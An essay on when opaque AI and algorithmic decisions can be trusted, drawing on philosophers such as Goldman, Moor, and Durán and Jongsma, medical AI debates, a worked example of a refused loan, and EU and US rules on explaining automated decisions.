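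A novice can check a record because some claims become easier to verify with time. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, most people could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a repair worked. The argument is weaker under fuzzy standards, because no later event will reveal whether a ten-year prison sentence was fair. Goldman also accepts that novices often can't get a record, as when a juror can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right.

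In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls the medical version of this position the Validation View. On this view, doctors may use an opaque system's output once the system has passed the kinds of tests that drugs and devices have to pass. Its defenders point out that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilizes mood.

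Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that removing more tissue made a recurrence less likely. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because those who took the supplements were getting more cancer than those who did not.

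If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients may die of a missed diagnosis. Critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject that charge in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, arguing that a system's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque system in 95% and a readable one in 92%. If doctors always follow the readable system but follow the opaque one in only half of cases, chosen at random, they will be right in 92% of cases with the readable system and 90% with the opaque one. A hospital can test whether its doctors behave like this. If they follow the opaque system whenever they should, the readable one loses this advantage.

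Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why doctors can be justified in believing an output that nobody can trace. In their account, which they call computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They consider four kinds of evidence for this:

- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data
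- tests of whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts

Staff may therefore trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable program without following its calculations. A busy doctor could hardly collect all this evidence alone. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) build on the account in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* and call for an institutionalized division of the work.

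Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation software can replace such evidence. A program that highlights the important parts of a scan may be as opaque as the system it is supposed to explain, so someone has to show that it highlights the right parts. Holm adds that the highlighting shows where the system found something important but not what it found. Doctors are likely to assume that it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Researchers can still test an explanation program on cases where they know what the system relied on, but the explanations then need a good record of their own.

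### Reliable for which patients?

A patient wants to know about their own case, which a record covering a group of cases doesn't settle. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that diagnoses how serious a cancer is. A toxic factory has raised the risk in one zip code, so the system correctly treats doubtful scans from there as more serious. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep treating doubtful scans from that zip code as more serious, and some patients may have operations they don't need.

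If few patients live in that zip code, the system's overall accuracy might hardly change, so a doctor who quoted that figure to a patient from there could badly mislead her.

The assessor could check the system's record on patients like her, but these could be patients from her zip code, women from her zip code, or women over 60 with doubtful scans. If the assessor keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually contain only her, and the system has no record on her. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and statistics alone can't solve it. Someone has to judge which differences between patients are likely to affect the system's reliability.

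Reasons can help with that judgment. A doctor who learns that the zip code raised the estimate, and who knows that the factory has closed, can discount the estimate straight away. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomized trials could reveal the overtreatment, because an unnecessary operation is hard to recognize afterwards. Even if trials are the only good way to measure overtreatment, a list of the factors behind each diagnosis could give someone a reason to run one.

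The objection also weakens the comparison with aspirin. Véliz and colleagues point out that the way aspirin works doesn't change over time, whereas many opaque systems change as they receive new data. A system's reliability can also differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

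The argument so far is about evidence, so a sufficiently detailed and recent record would answer it. Choosing a treatment raises a different issue. Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the prediction and put safety first.

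Someone has to give the parents a reason for choosing one course, and a record of accurate predictions doesn't provide that reason. If the system recommends a treatment instead of predicting a risk, it may already have made the choice. Véliz and colleagues worry that patients couldn't then tell what assumptions were behind the recommendation, such as how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life.

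Holm discusses a case in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, and lists the likely side effects. He argues that she and her doctor are supposed to make this decision together, so she needs to know why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the others, not only that the system is very accurate. He limits the claim to shared decisions, and accepts that doctors may sometimes defer to a system on its record alone.

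Durán and Jongsma think such a conversation can go well without an explanation of the algorithm, provided the system ranks several treatments and the doctor can explain the risks and implications of each. This seems enough if the patient is deciding which outcome she prefers. It is less satisfactory if she asks why the system ranks a smaller operation so low for her, because the ranking might depend on a fact about her that is out of date or wrong.

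### Correct decisions on unacceptable grounds

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to computer judges and psychiatrists whether or not they made mistakes. In a passage that Moor quotes, he allowed that they might sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to people trying to make decisions in a foreign culture.

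Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community he visits, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating infections. There may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but an informed outsider can still be competent. Moor also argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's internal workings or justifications must always be unacceptable. He thought a computer could conceivably defend its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice.

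This is a good answer to the words "always and necessarily" but a weaker one to the rest of the objection, since Weizenbaum had already granted that the decisions might be correct. Suppose a program predicts better than any parole board which prisoners will commit new crimes, and one of the facts it uses is whether a prisoner's father went to prison. A prisoner could accept that the prediction was accurate and still object that his father's crimes are no reason to keep him locked up, and making the program more accurate would not answer that objection.

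To exclude such grounds, someone has to find out what the program actually relies on, and a respectable justification may not reveal this. Rubel, Castro and Pham likewise argue in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* that people who look only for bias and harm will miss part of what can be wrong with these systems. Their cases come from criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation.

The Houston school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers from their students' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. They didn't have to show that the formula was usually wrong. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

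### Someone to answer for the decision

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, object that a machine can't vouch for what it says. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action, because the speaker takes on responsibility for defending the claim and behaving consistently with it. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old says that the house is on fire without knowing that this is a reason to leave, so he doesn't grasp what his words commit him to.

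They add the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If asserting requires responsibility, a machine can't assert anything. Its output resembles the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor, but the parrot isn't answerable for the claim. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a person must vouch for the machine, because otherwise its output is worthless as evidence.

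"Worthless" sounds too strong for a reliable parrot. They would presumably say that whoever has observed the parrot's reliability and draws the inference is vouching for it. But they also accept that someone with sound judgment may be able to vouch for a machine after long observation, even without being able to explain how it works. Their argument therefore shows that a person has to be prepared to give reasons, which may include a good record, but not that the machine has to give any.

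Moor would agree with much of this. He wrote that "one cannot sue a computer" and that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how good its decisions are and why it should be making them. He feared that economic pressure would discourage people from asking.

The practical test for an assessor is to find out who will answer for a disputed decision. That person needs to know where the system has proved reliable and have the authority to reverse its decisions. If a bank names a junior clerk who has neither the knowledge nor the authority, it has only found someone to blame. Sparrow and Flenady consider it unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they had no way to check.

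### One refused loan

Ana, a hypothetical nurse, applies to borrow €12,000. The lender uses a program to score applications and approves those with at least 620 points. The program has a good record, since 97% of approved borrowers have repaid. Ana's application gets 575 points.

| Item | Points now | Possible change | Points after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment last year | 0 | Remove it, because it belongs to another woman with the same name | 30 |
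| Four months in her current job | 5 | Count the nine years she spent on the same ward through an agency | 25 |
| Repayments would take 38% of her income | 20 | Borrow €9,000 instead | 35 |
| Everything else | 550 | None | 550 |

The first item lets Ana find an error. Correcting it brings her to 605 points, which is still too few. The facts in the second item are accurate, but she can argue that the lender is reading them unfairly. If the lender agrees, she has 625 points and gets the loan. If it refuses, she can change her application and borrow €9,000, which gives her exactly 620.

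Ana could have done none of this with a letter that gave only her score and the pass mark, or with the lender's repayment figures. The program followed its rules correctly, and the mistake was in her file. The mistake would probably never count against the program's record, because the lender, having refused Ana, would not find out that she would have repaid.

If a lender gives reasons, some applicants will learn to gain points without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by moving a debt where the program doesn't count it. The lender may then have to use facts that are harder to manipulate, even if they predict repayment slightly less well. The reasons also have to be the real ones. If the lender blamed Ana's income when it had refused her because of the missed payment, she could spend a year looking for a better-paid job and be refused again.

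### What the law requires

European and American law both require reasons in cases like Ana's, but they require different reasons. Under the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer's finances were inadequate according to an automated credit assessment.

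The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, much as Ana's table does. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

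The EU's newer consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, is even closer to Ana's situation. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request that a person review the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of high-risk systems, which include most systems that score individuals' credit. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the Act's general timetable, the article applies from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, including the rule that classifies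 these systems as high-risk. A lender might argue that Article 86 has little effect until then, so anyone relying on it should check the amended text. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and Ana would probably do better with the credit directive.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and there is no exception for models too complex to explain. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

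But an American lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Ana might read only "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of employment". She could find the error from those reasons, but she wouldn't learn that borrowing €9,000 would be enough.

None of these duties depends on how often the lender's program is wrong, so the lender would owe Ana the same explanation even if the program had never made a mistake.

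### Whether people prefer accuracy or explanations

In the Danish experiment reported in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Thomas Ploug and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary AI systems for hospitals. The choices varied in six ways, including how accurate the system was, how well it explained its decisions and how severe the disease was. The researchers calculated how much each feature influenced the choices.

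Whether a doctor kept final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, explanations for 27.3%, and testing for discrimination for 14.8%. Accuracy and the other two features together accounted for only 11.1%.

The weight of a feature in such an experiment depends on how much it varies between the options. If every system is right between 90% and 95% of the time, accuracy will affect people's choices less than if some are right only half the time. So the result doesn't show that Danes would accept many more wrong diagnoses in return for explanations.

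Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues asked about the trade-off more directly and got a different answer. Their paper, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. People valued explanations whether the system was more or less accurate, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

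The two results are compatible if people want both accuracy and explanations, and will give up explanations only for a real gain in accuracy. The results can help a hospital choose between systems. They have less bearing on what a lender owes Ana, because she would need to find the error in her file just as much even if most people preferred a slightly more accurate program.

### Who sets the standard

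If a computer's medical decisions saved many lives, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to decide for themselves. He also thought it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than people would make, to spare them dangerous or extremely boring work. In each case, he wanted people to ask whether using the computer would better serve their goals and values.

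That test requires goals and values to begin with, which is why Moor made his one exception, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which take priority. His examples of basic goals are promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth. There are no further goals by which to judge a decision about these, so neither a computer nor a person could build up a record of making it well. The exception rests on Moor's premise that computers should work for our ends, and a computer that could change those ends might put its own welfare above ours.

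Moor thought this ruled out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. But his exception also covers priorities, and computers may have to set those quite often. Suppose Ana's lender lets its program choose the pass mark. Lowering it from 620 to 600 would admit another 100 borrowers, of whom 88 would repay and 12 would default. Someone has to decide whether helping the 88 is worth the lender's losses on the other 12 and the trouble those 12 would face. If the program decides, it ranks one goal above another, even though nobody asked it to choose values.

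Deborah Johnson argues that Moor's exception can't work because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of “Algorithmic bias”*, another philosopher, Gabbrielle Johnson, argues that developers make value judgments when they choose a program's goal, its criteria for success, what counts as a mistake and which data matter. For example, the American health program used cost to measure patients' needs, and this seemingly technical choice of target affected who received care.

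If the lender's assessor follows Moor, she should have the lender list its aims for its loans in order of importance. She should then find where the program has to choose between those aims, such as when setting the pass mark, and make sure that a person chooses instead. She should also ask why, given those aims, a program should be making the decisions at all.

If the assessor accepts Deborah Johnson's objection, it isn't enough for a person to control the pass mark. Values also shape the decision to predict defaults instead of hardship, the choice of which years of data the program learned from, and the rule that treats agency nurses as new employees. The assessor has to trace each of these to someone who can defend it, and check again whenever the lender changes the program. She might start with the agency rule, because Ana has already asked for the reason behind it.
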